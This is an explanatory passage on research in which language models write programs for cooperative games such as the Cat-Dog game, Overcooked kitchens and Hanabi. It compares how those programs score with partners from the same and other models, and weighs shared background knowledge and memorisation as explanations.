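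In their version of the Cat-Dog game, two strangers could always net 5 points after giving up 5 to show Bob the animal. The programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.41 when paired with other programs by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with programs by other models.

The models identified the safe option, but because it meant losing 5 points, they often used a code based on word order instead. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit bulb meant a dog.

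Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. This raised the average score from −0.51 to 4.46 when programs written by different models played the Cat-Dog game together, but it had little effect on programs in most of the other games. The similar warning in the later study may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The later study also used newer models and let them test their programs. To see how much the testing mattered, Chirra and colleagues had three models write programs in one step, without testing. Astra's one-step programs still beat the strongest trained agents in cross-play in nine of ten settings, with Hanabi the exception, so the newer models account for much of the change. Testing and revision improved on the model's first attempt in all 30 comparisons.

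More capable models don't always coordinate better. When Hayler and colleagues had models choose moves directly in the Cat-Dog game, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never revealed it at the lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at the highest.

Yet Sol and Opus 5 both wrote programs that did well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens, perhaps partly because sharing information there gives up a smaller fraction of the reward. Pressing the recipe button gives up a quarter of a 20-point dish, while revealing the animal gives up half of a 10-point reward.

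### What the models already knew

Language models share much background knowledge, which can help separately written programs agree. People similarly coordinate by choosing an option because it stands out, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Thomas Schelling's work on focal points. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, two equally good codes each earned 10 points, and a safe option earned 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 because most matched the letters to the numbers in order, using the alphabet in a way that an agent trained from scratch can't.

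Shared knowledge alone can't explain the effect of changing the goal, because the models had the same knowledge under both goals. But it may have allowed them to act on the better goal by helping them predict what another program would do.

A model might also have memorised the kitchens or their solutions. Chirra and colleagues checked this by asking four models about OvercookedV2. Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, describe their coordination problems or draw their layouts. Fable named all six, but none of the four models drew any layout exactly. If memorised solutions were the main reason for the high scores, Fable should have done much better than Astra, but Fable's programs averaged 176 points in cross-play and Astra's averaged 170.

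The good scores in the two new kitchens also make memorisation an unlikely explanation. These checks don't rule out more general shared habits, such as giving way to a partner who is carrying a finished dish. Such habits could make programs compatible even in a kitchen no model had seen.

Prior knowledge probably mattered more in Hanabi. The four models got 83% to 89% of the marks on questions about the H-group conventions, and 42% to 75% on worked examples. Even without the guide, Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, far above the 5.56 of the best trained agents. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the programs' success comes from what the models learned before the experiment.

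### No games with people

Chirra and colleagues tested the programs only in simulation and warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. The Hanabi partners were bots based on human play or human conventions, but the kitchen partners were other programs, also written under instructions to work with unfamiliar partners. The study doesn't show how the programs would cope with a person who misses a signal, forgets the recipe or leaves plates on the counters.
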